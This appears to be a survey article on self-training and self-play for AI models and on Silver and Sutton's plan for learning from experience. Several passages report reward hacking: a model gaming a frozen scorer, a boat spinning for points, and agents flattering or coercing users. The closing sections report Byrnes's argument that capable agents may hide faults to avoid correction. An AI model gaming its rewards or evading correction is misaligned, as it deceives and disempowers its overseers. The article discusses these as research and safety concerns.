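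The Solver can collapse too. Under one popular reinforcement learning method, it soon gave nearly the same proof on every attempt at a theorem, so its attempts either all succeeded or all failed. The Conjecturer got no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the Solver only on correct proofs of theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts.

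### What people supplied to the theorem prover

Lean checks the proofs, so nobody had to write any for this run. The other human inputs were substantial:

- The targets came from a collection of mathematics problems, from grade school to undergraduate level, that other software had translated into Lean. Bailey and colleagues used two existing provers to remove easy problems, took a sample of 5,000, and then removed those that GPT-5 mini judged impossible.
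- The starting model brought its pretraining and its earlier training in Lean.
- The Guide's prompt took a long trial run to write. The researchers read the theorems that the Conjecturer produced, identified flaws, and reworded the prompt so that the Guide would mark such theorems down.
- The starting model gave properly formatted scores only 54.7% of the time, so the researchers first trained the Guide on 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini.
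- The researchers also wrote the Conjecturer's prompt and the reward formula. They withheld reward from any proof that used Lean's `try` command, because the Solver kept getting caught in infinite loops with it.

The targets count as curated data under the definition used here, even though they came without answers. The Guide's prompt also contains a human judgement about what makes a theorem worth studying, so people decided which kinds of new theorem earn the Conjecturer a reward.

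### Self-set problems in software and simulated worlds

Lean can check a proof of any theorem the Conjecturer writes, whereas each software problem needs its own tests. In Meta's Self-play SWE-RL, one model learns both to plant bugs in real programs and to repair them. The model still trains on human-written code, although nobody describes the bugs for it.

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) has a model write complete training environments in Python, including how each one responds to actions and awards points. The same model then learns to act in them. Because the model also writes the scoring code, SPADE has less outside checking than Absolute Zero, though more than systems such as R-Zero, which have no verifier.

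To reward useful environments, SPADE has the model write a hint for each one and compares scores with and without it:

$$r = \text{average score with the hint} - \text{average score without it}.$$

An environment gets no reward if it is impossible, because the hint doesn't help, or if it is easy, because the model doesn't need the hint. In one of the paper's examples, a hint raised the average score on a puzzle about audio signals from 0.30 to 0.65, for a reward of 0.35. The final formula combines this reward with a larger bonus for environments that the model wins 40% to 60% of the time. That avoids the incentive in Absolute Zero's formula to write problems that the solver almost never gets right.

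The environments still needed human-written material to stay varied. SPADE normally shows the model passages from 15,000 mathematics and science documents as starting points. Without them, the number of effectively different environments per hundred fell from 68 to 4, and late in the run the model wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. Liu and colleagues cite a similar finding by Hamish Ivison (2026), whose proposer, without outside text, settled on a handful of nearly identical programs. When he added a reward for variety, the proposer learned to exploit that reward.

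On eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and puzzles, the average score of a model with 30 billion weights rose from 50.2 to 58.3 with the documents, but only to 53.5 without them. Training on 400 hand-built environments gave 53.0. The 53.5 is a peak score, which the version without documents reached early before declining.

The generator in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* used no human documents, but its designers wrote a rule that made it draw on many different kinds of program. Whether they used documents or a rule, people had to supply something to keep the problems varied, because the reward for difficulty didn't keep them varied.

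## Language models that grade themselves

Code interpreters and proof checkers can't verify the answers to most questions. Researchers have therefore tried to replace them with signals from the model itself, mainly how often its answers to the same question agree and how confident it is in them.

### Reward by majority vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL: Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, had a model answer each question many times, treated the most common answer as correct, and rewarded every answer that matched it. They trained on the test questions without the solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B more than doubled its first-attempt score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It also scored higher than the original model's majority vote, which is possible because the method takes a new majority vote after every update.

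R-Zero, which Huang, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, does without human-written questions as well. A Challenger writes questions and a Solver answers them, and both start from the same pretrained model. If $p$ is the share of the Solver's answers that match the most common one, the Challenger earns

$$1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|,$$

minus a penalty for near-duplicate questions. A question that splits the Solver evenly earns 1, and one with 90% agreement earns 0.2. The Solver then trains on the questions with middling agreement, using the majority answer as the label. An ambiguous question with no right answer can also split the vote, and it earns the Challenger just as much.

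Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 6?" nine times, giving 102 six times and 92 three times. Each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, for an average of 0.67. Training subtracts that average from each reward, so each 102 scores 0.33 and each 92 scores −0.67. The model becomes more likely to answer 102, which is correct.

Now suppose a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The model is asked for the price of the ball nine times. It outputs 10p six times and the correct answer, 5p, three times. The rewards are the same as before, so training makes 10p more likely and 5p less likely. The mistake also gets harder to outvote. If the model outputs 10p 60% of the time and 5p otherwise, 10p wins 73% of nine-answer votes. At 70% it wins 90%, and at 80% it wins 98%. Once all nine answers agree, every reward equals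 the average, so training no longer changes the answer.

Mistakes do less harm when they are scattered. If three answers agree on one wrong number and the other six are all different, at least five of those six are wrong and correctly get zero reward. Zuo and colleagues give this as one reason the method tolerates bad labels. But the majority answer is wrong more often as the questions get harder. In R-Zero's own evaluation, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63% over three iterations.

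### Reward by confidence

Intuitor, a method from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), scores an answer by how confident the model was while writing it. At each token the model gives a probability $p_t$ to every token in its vocabulary, and the reward is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t),$$

where $T$ is the length of the answer, $U$ gives every token the same probability, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 score 0.90, while 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 score only 0.05. The formula takes no account of whether the favoured token is right.

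Small Qwen models trained with Intuitor on mathematics problems did about as well on mathematics tests as models rewarded for correct answers, and improved more at writing code. When a frozen copy of the model scored the answers, the model in training learned to raise its score by appending an easy, already solved problem. Scoring with the current model prevented this. People still chose the problems, so the only human input Intuitor removes is the answers.

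### Random rewards that work

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how much the reward matters at all. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, some of them deliberately useless, and measured the gain on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The majority answer | 27.1 |
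| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the right format | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so it can't have taught the model any. Shao and colleagues trace its effect to the training algorithm's PPO-style limit on each update. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 could rise to 1.08 before the limit applied. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the limit only restricts decreases for that token. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. When the researchers removed the limit, the gains from random rewards disappeared.

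Training strengthened this model's habit of reasoning by writing Python code, without running it. Its answers were more often correct when they included code, and the share that did rose from 65% to over 90%, even under useless rewards. Llama and OLMo models lacked such a habit, and the same rewards often failed to help them.

This implies that a gain on a Qwen model is weak evidence that self-grading teaches anything new. It also supports the view, from the dispute over base models, that much of this training brings out existing abilities. A fair test would include a random reward and a second family of models. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports R-Zero's results on a second family. R-Zero raised Qwen3-8B's score on the 2024 AIME from 10.4% to 14.9%, but Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 5.9% to 5.1%.

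### The gate and the reward

A self-training system decides both which problems to train on and how to score the answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied these decisions separately. In their main task, Qwen3-4B-Base writes short Python programs and predicts their outputs, much as in Absolute Zero. A strict gate runs each program twice and admits it to the training pool only if it finishes and gives the same output both times. With the gate off, every proposal in a readable format enters the pool.

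The Solver earns its reward for matching either the interpreter's output or its own other attempts. In the second case, an answer that matches $k$ of 16 attempts, including itself, earns $k/16$. The Proposer earns more when the Solver does worse, measured against either the interpreter's output or the output the Proposer claimed its program would give.

The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operators, where every valid program returns a single whole number. Before training, the model scored about 14% on the Python task and 53% on the tiny-language task.

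| Gate | Proposer judged by | Solver rewarded for | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Interpreter | Correctness | 71% | 61% |
| Strict | Interpreter | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| Strict | Own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Interpreter | Correctness | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claim | Correctness | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

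With the strict gate, all three combinations of rewards were stable, and rewarding agreement worked nearly as well as rewarding correctness. Without it, every Python run collapsed. The Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer on every attempt, and within about 200 steps that answer was almost always wrong. According to Pu and colleagues, the Solvers rewarded for correctness failed because the pool filled with programs whose output changed from run to run, so even the interpreter's answer was a poor label. That can't happen in the tiny language, where the Solvers rewarded for correctness stayed near their starting score.

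The difference on Python is too large to be due to chance. The gains in the tiny language are less certain, because each score comes from 150 problems and has a standard error of about four points.

Surprisingly, with the gate off and agreement rewarded, a proposer judged by the interpreter caused a faster collapse than one judged by its own claims. Pu and colleagues suggest that the interpreter-judged proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the Solver can reach agreement more easily. Another possible reason is that the reward formula gives this proposer the most reward for programs that the Solver gets wrong, including those on which all the Solver's answers agree.

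### The interpreter behind the gate

The gate is itself an external check. In the third row of the table, neither reward uses the interpreter's output, but the interpreter has already removed every program without a stable answer. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn without anyone marking its answers when something outside the model guarantees that each question has a stable answer. R-Zero has no such guarantee for its questions, since its filter relies on agreement among the Solver's own answers.

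When Pu and colleagues admitted 5% of the programs that failed the check, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy during training grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy hardly changed, falling from 67.4% to 66.8%, so someone watching only the tests would have missed the problem. Accuracy was still 65.1% when they admitted 20% of the failing programs, but it was 0.4% when they admitted 40%.

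The harm from a small leak is less clear. One run kept the strict gate for 150 steps and then switched to a 5% leak. Its accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for a run that stayed strict. Yet the same leak did little harm when it was present from the start. Either the timing matters or single runs vary a lot.

A model can also stop improving even with a strict gate. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool, and learning stalled once the Solver had exhausted the older problems.

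### Where R-Zero and G-Zero stop

Several groups have found that R-Zero stops improving early, though they disagree about when. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *R-Diverse* that its average mathematics score with a four-billion-weight model rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third iteration, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. In other comparisons, R-Zero peaked at the second or fourth iteration.

G-Zero extends self-training to requests such as writing and advice, where final answers rarely match exactly and a vote is useless. A Proposer writes a request and a hint. A Generator answers without the hint, and the program measures how much less probable the hint makes that answer:

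$$\delta = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\log p(a_t\mid q, a_{<t})-\log p(a_t\mid q,h,a_{<t})\bigr],$$

where $q$ is the request, $h$ is the hint and $a_1,\dots,a_T$ are the tokens of the answer. If the tokens have a typical probability of 0.5 without the hint and 0.4 with it, $\delta$ is 0.22. The Proposer earns $\delta$, with deductions for long hints and repeated requests. The Generator then answers again with the hint and trains to prefer that answer to the unaided one.

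A false hint can also receive a high reward. If the model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital, a hint that it is Sydney makes the model's answer much less probable. Training uses only the half of the pairs with the lowest $\delta$, which probably removes some of these cases, but nothing checks whether the hint was true. Huang and colleagues prove that the method works in an idealised setting, provided few of the preferred answers are actually worse.

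*G-Zero* reports two rounds, over which the average across seven measures rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for Qwen3-8B and from 42.8 to 43.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. The evidence that G-Zero then declines comes from a competing system's paper, *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), in which both G-Zero and R-Zero peak at the second iteration.

### A judge that keeps training

J-Zero adds a third model, the Judge, which scores the Solver's answers. A Judge that trained on its own scores would reinforce its own mistakes, so Chu and colleagues give it pairs of answers whose order they assume from how the answers were produced. In some pairs, the Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's, because only the Solver trains to answer well. In others, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks should beat one that the Solver wrote in a single attempt. If the Judge gives the two answers scores $J^+$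 and $J^-$, its loss is

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(J^+-J^-)}},$$

which falls as the supposedly better answer's score pulls ahead.

Chu and colleagues checked the assumed order by using Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from Anthropic, to compare the answers. In the first iteration, its choices matched the assumed order for 87.9% of the first kind of pair but only 21.1% of the second, so most labels for the second kind were probably wrong. Agreement on the second kind passed 50% in the fourth iteration and later reached 70% to 80%, as the Solver got better at the subtasks. Agreement on the first kind fell to about 66%.

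J-Zero's scores rose through all ten iterations. These are the best averages for Qwen3-4B-Base on tests with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks:

| System | Checkable | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The frozen-Judge version levelled off after about three iterations, which is good evidence that continuing to train the Judge helps. But it had already achieved 7.8 of the full version's 9.5-point gain on checkable tests and 6.8 of its 11.2-point gain on open-ended ones. The Judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, a model trained on preference data that people and AI systems had curated together, so J-Zero's "zero data" label applies only to the training that followed. R-Zero and G-Zero have no such model, so much of J-Zero's lead over them may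 come from the human judgements in that preference data.

Another risk is that the language models grading the open-ended tests may share the Judge's preferences. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 150 examples designed to expose a bias towards length, formatting or a confident tone. Two specialised reward models chose the better answer only 47% and 43% of the time, but both reached 65% when given explicit criteria. The paper didn't test Skywork's model, but the result is a reason to trust J-Zero's gains on checkable tests more than those on open-ended tests.

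### Competing explanations for the decline

Chu and colleagues blame a fixed Judge, which stops being useful once the Solver's answers are too good for it to tell apart. That explanation doesn't apply to R-Zero, which has no Judge.

Li and colleagues blame repetition. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares the wording of questions within one batch, so the Challenger can reuse old questions or change only their surface details. For example, a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits can be solved the same way as one about vehicles and wheels. When GPT-4o compared R-Zero's new questions with similar earlier ones, the share it judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84% over the run, even as the repetition penalty fell.

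R-Diverse is designed to reduce repetition. It uses another model to turn each question into a short program that solves it, and penalises programs that resemble earlier ones. It also trains on stored questions. Its average mathematics score rose over five iterations to 52.6, compared with 49.6 without the penalty and the stored questions. This is decent evidence that repetition causes part of the decline, though GPT-4o still classified 53% of R-Diverse's later questions as repeats.

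Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, offer a broader account, in which the loop declines because its data stops containing anything new. They train a small language model on the questions and answers from one round, then measure how much worse it predicts the next round's:

$$C_t=\bar\ell(D_t)-\bar\ell(D_{t-1}),$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the small model's average loss and $D_t$ is the data from round $t$. They call this the learnable information gain. If the loss is 1.10 on the old round and 1.35 on the new one, the gain is 0.25. In a 15-round run of R-Zero, the gain reached zero in round 3, accuracy peaked in round 4, and it then fell from 43.0% to 28.9%.

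The model's solutions also became less varied. With eight attempts per problem, the average number of different correct solutions fell from 2.64 to 1.41. Some of that drop came from fewer correct answers, but the number of different solutions per correct answer also fell, from about 0.77 to 0.61.

Wang and colleagues found the same rise and fall in all six systems they ran, including R-Diverse and Absolute Zero. Absolute Zero's interpreter supplies correct answers, so wrong majority labels can't fully explain the pattern. R-Diverse's five good iterations may have ended before its decline began.

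The measure is useful for deciding when to stop. Stopping when the gain stayed low for two rounds raised the systems' average accuracy from 39.0 to 46.3, within a point of the average from stopping each system at its best round. But the measure doesn't distinguish learnable novelty from noise, so a round of random text would also produce a large gain, as with the noisy television.

### Model collapse and fresh data

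Models also lose variety when they train on generated text without any reward. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process. Later models first lost rare content and eventually produced nonsense. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

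Sampling alone can make a rare phrase disappear from a model's output. Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of sentences and each model learns from 100 sentences written by the previous one. The chance that none of the 100 contains the phrase is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A model that only copies its data can't bring back a lost phrase. If people write ten of the 100 sentences each time, the phrase has about a 10% chance of returning in each generation.

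How much human data is needed to prevent deterioration depends on how it is used in training. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in each round, the models deteriorated much less. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the error of a simple linear model keeps growing if each generation's data replaces the last, but stays below a fixed limit if the original data and all later data remain in use. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad and colleagues (2024) found that reusing a fixed set of real images only delayed the decline of image generators, while adding enough new real images in every generation prevented it.

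New information can come from sources other than text or pictures that people made. AlphaZero trained only on its own games without collapsing this way, because the rules determined the true result of every game.

Self-training language models seem to benefit from small amounts of human data. Yu and colleagues, who tested the judges above, measured the variety of requests that models wrote, using a score roughly equal to the number of distinct kinds of request. The best score among the models was 12.0 without examples, and prompting with a whole set of human examples raised the score to 29.1.

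In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) added human examples to R-Zero's training. The examples came from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. They showed the Challenger up to five examples at a time and also trained the Solver on them. Qwen3-8B averaged 53.7 over nine tests with R-Zero, 55.1 with about 2,300 human examples and 56.7 with about 11,600. A model trained on all 232,000 scored 56.0. They also changed how training problems were chosen, so the human examples may not explain the whole gain.

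## The plan to learn from experience alone, and who writes the reward

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn mainly from the measured consequences of their actions. For example, someone can test a fitness plan by following it for three months and seeing whether their resting heart rate falls. A code interpreter can't check the plan, and neither can a vote among a model's own answers.

Silver and Sutton's essay divides the recent history of AI into three eras. In the era of simulation, programs such as AlphaZero discovered knowledge for themselves, but only in closed problems with a precisely defined reward. In the era of human data, language models took on a far wider range of tasks but lost this ability. Silver and Sutton expect the era of experience to combine the strengths of both.

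They support the change with a thought experiment. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each view by testing it against the world, which an agent that only imitates them can't do. This is a better argument than the claim that imitators can never beat their teachers, because it concerns mistakes that everyone in the data shares.

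### Learning in the world

Silver and Sutton's agent would learn from one continuing stream of experience. Current language models mostly handle short conversations and carry little from one to the next. A health agent connected to someone's wearable device could instead adjust its advice over many months, and it could recommend steps that have no immediate benefit but help later.

The agent would act as well as talk. It might run code, use a computer through the same interface a person uses, or operate a robotic arm in a laboratory. It would plan with a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of its actions. Before recommending a local gym, for example, the health agent would predict how the recommendation would affect the user's heart rate and sleep.

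The plan departs most from current practice in how it rewards the agent. People who train language models often judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement" and argue that it limits the agent, because an idea that the judge fails to appreciate earns no reward. They prefer "grounded rewards", which measure the consequences of what the agent does. People can still supply these rewards, as long as they report a consequence. For example, someone who eats a cake can report whether it was tasty, whereas an expert who rates the recipe after only reading it is prejudging it.

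Real consequences take time to observe. A wearable device records 365 nights of sleep a year, while simulated robots and self-taught game-playing programs needed thousands or millions of attempts. Silver and Sutton suggest that the slowness of physical experience may have a safety benefit, because it may hold back AI systems that improve themselves. It is also a serious practical problem for their plan, though less so for agents that work with software, where an action can take a fraction of a second.

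### A reward that the user can adjust

Silver and Sutton list dozens of quantities that could serve as rewards, including exam results, crop yields, profit and energy consumption. An agent that pursued only one of them wouldn't be much use to people with other goals. They therefore suggest a second neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and outputs a single number, the reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's later feedback would train it to combine them better.

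Here is an invented version that uses a weighted sum in place of a network. Let $h$ be the fall in resting heart rate in beats per minute, $s$ the change in nightly sleep in hours, and $k$ the change in daily steps in thousands. The reward is

$$r = w_h h + w_s s + w_k k.$$

| Plan | $h$ | $s$ | $k$ | Reward with weights 1, 1, 1 | Reward with weights 1, 4, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long runs late at night | 3 | −1 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
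| Shorter runs at lunchtime | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

With equal weights, the agent learns to recommend the late runs. The user tries them, sleeps badly and gives a low satisfaction score. Training on that score raises the weight on sleep and lowers the weight on steps, so the agent recommends lunchtime runs instead. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, where the top level optimises user feedback and the bottom level optimises measurements from the world. They hope that a small amount of human data can direct a large amount of learning, much as AlphaProof started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more.

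Under this plan, people don't have to mark every action, but they still shape the reward. The user sets the goal and judges the results. Other people chose what the device measures, or wrote the Spanish exam whose results reward a language tutor. Silver and Sutton acknowledge in a footnote that one can view the user's feedback as the agent's overall reward, and the combined measurements as an intrinsic reward that helps the agent obtain it. They don't explain how the reward network would first learn that "fitness" is related to heart rate, though the obvious source is text that people wrote.

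### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue a more radical version of this plan. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* gives his aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the intended system as a "superlearner" that would acquire everything from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience, without pretraining or imitation. They work for Sequoia, one of the company's investors, so their account is sympathetic.

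Fortune (2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion. Sovereign AI (2026), a British state fund, announced its own investment the same month. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, according to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

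As of early October 2026, however, Ineffable doesn't appear to have published any technical results. Its funding shows that investors believe in the idea and in Silver, whose record is exceptional, but it is not evidence that the idea works.

Huang and Lin also say that the superlearner will have "a world built to teach it". Someone has to build that world, and its contents will matter a lot, as they did in hide-and-seek. A learner that uses no human examples could still depend heavily on the people who decide what there is to discover and what earns a reward.

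### A learning rule that people didn't write

Junhyuk Oh, one of Ineffable's new cofounders, led a study at DeepMind that removed a different human input. People normally write the rule that turns an agent's experience into changes to its weights, such as PPO, which trained the hide-and-seek agents and the self-taught drivers. Lehman (2025), in a commentary in *Nature*, points out that human programmers still write these rules even as machine learning relies less on their expertise elsewhere. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained a network to do this instead.

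They called this the meta-network. An agent plays a game, and its own network produces a probability for each action along with several predictions, some of which have no meaning fixed in advance. The meta-network receives a record of what the agent did, predicted and earned, and outputs targets for the agent to move towards. If $f_\theta$ stands for the outputs of an agent with weights $\theta$, $T_\eta$ for the targets from a meta-network with weights $\eta$, and $D$ for the gap between them, each of the agent's updates is roughly

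$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta D(f_\theta, T_\eta).$$

After several such updates, the program measures how much reward $J$ the agent now earns and adjusts the meta-network to increase it:

$$\eta \leftarrow \eta + \beta\,\nabla_\eta J(\theta).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the step sizes. The second gradient measures how slightly different targets would have changed the agent's reward. The program can calculate it because the agent's new weights depend on the targets it received.

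Because many agents in different games share one meta-network, training favours an update rule that works across games. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), an earlier study led by Oh, also derived one update rule from the training of many separate agents.

The new rule beat the best human-designed rules on Atari games. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the study, reports a score of 13.86, averaged over the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human reference player scores 1. Because the researchers discovered the rule on Atari games, its success on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three sets of games not used in the discovery, is better evidence that it is generally useful. A second version, discovered on a more varied set of environments, performed even better.

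Oh and colleagues also examined what the agents' predictions had come to represent, which no one had specified in advance. Some predictions identified large upcoming rewards, and others indicated how undecided the agent's future choices would be.

But the meta-network needs $J$, and people wrote the scores that $J$ adds up. Suppose a game offers either one coin now or a key to a room with ten coins. A rule that credits actions only with immediate reward produces agents that take the coin, while a rule that also credits later reward produces agents that take the key. Training favours the second rule because its agents finish with more points. If the designers had left the room empty, training would have favoured the first rule. The study supports Sutton's bitter lesson about the design of learning rules, but it still leaves people to choose the reward.

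### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motives, replied to Silver and Sutton's essay in 2025. He agrees that agents trained largely on experience could become far more capable than people, but he objects that nobody knows how to write a reward that would make such an agent care about people's welfare.

Whether an agent can learn without a human reward is therefore a separate question from whether anyone will want the result. A system that taught itself physics from nothing would settle the first question in Silver's favour without answering Byrnes on the second. The two questions are hardly separate in Go, because people wanted a program that wins and the rules determine exactly who wins, but few other goals are so easy to write down.

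Byrnes describes two ways training can go wrong. First, an agent may earn its reward by means its designers didn't intend. A boat in a racing game, for example, scored points by spinning in circles while on fire, and an extreme version of the fitness agent might force its user to exercise on pain of death. Second, even with the right reward, an agent that plans ahead can go wrong because it compares plans using a learned estimate of reward, which can be wrong about situations the agent has never tried. Many people, for example, avoid an addictive drug because they have learned to judge it bad, although taking it would strongly activate the brain's reward system. That is good for them, but a designer who had written their reward would have failed to predict what they'd do.

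Byrnes also argues that dropping human data makes matters worse. A language model learns to imitate human text, so it tends to reproduce people's ordinary decency too. An agent that learns from experience can observe people being kind and learn to predict it, but predicting kindness gives it no reason to be kind itself. He thinks people get that reason from innate social drives, which nobody yet knows how to write as a reward.

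His later essay *Foom & Doom 2* stresses that designers write rewards in code, not in ordinary language. This point is weaker against Silver and Sutton's proposal, in which the reward network could take a request in words. But the network would probably learn what those words mean from human text, and the agent would be trained to raise the network's score. The agent might do this by finding inputs that the network misjudges, much as an adversary found positions that KataGo misjudged.

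### Whether feedback can correct the reward

Silver and Sutton anticipated part of this. They argue that people can correct a faulty reward by trial and error. In their example, an agent is rewarded for making paperclips, and people could change its reward at the first signs of concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources. People set goals for one another in a similar way and revise them when someone games the system. Silver and Sutton concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

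Byrnes answers that adjusting the mixture doesn't help if every available mixture is dangerous. He supports that premise with examples but doesn't prove it, so it may be too strong. But the user's feedback is also a measurement that the agent can influence. In the fitness example, the low score corrected an honest mistake about sleep. A more capable agent might learn that flattering the user, or making complaints unpleasant, raises the score more easily than good advice does.

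Byrnes also replies that programmers may not always be able to correct an agent. Watching an agent, finding the fault and changing the reward or the simulator works well today, as it did for the researchers who trained the self-taught drivers. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time, but he thinks it will fail once an agent can foresee that its programmers might change it, because the agent may then treat the change as an obstacle and hide whatever would prompt it. The driving agents had no way to do this, so the repairs to their simulators support Silver and Sutton's answer for current systems but don't test Byrnes's prediction.

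Rewarding only short-term results would reduce the danger. An agent told to improve someone's fitness over the next hour gains little from a plan to control their life. But such an agent loses the ability to pursue goals over months, which is one of the main attractions of the era of experience. Byrnes suspects that very capable agents will need long-term goals. He still thinks a solution probably exists, because some people are both highly capable and kind, and he thinks a reward system in the brain helped make them so.
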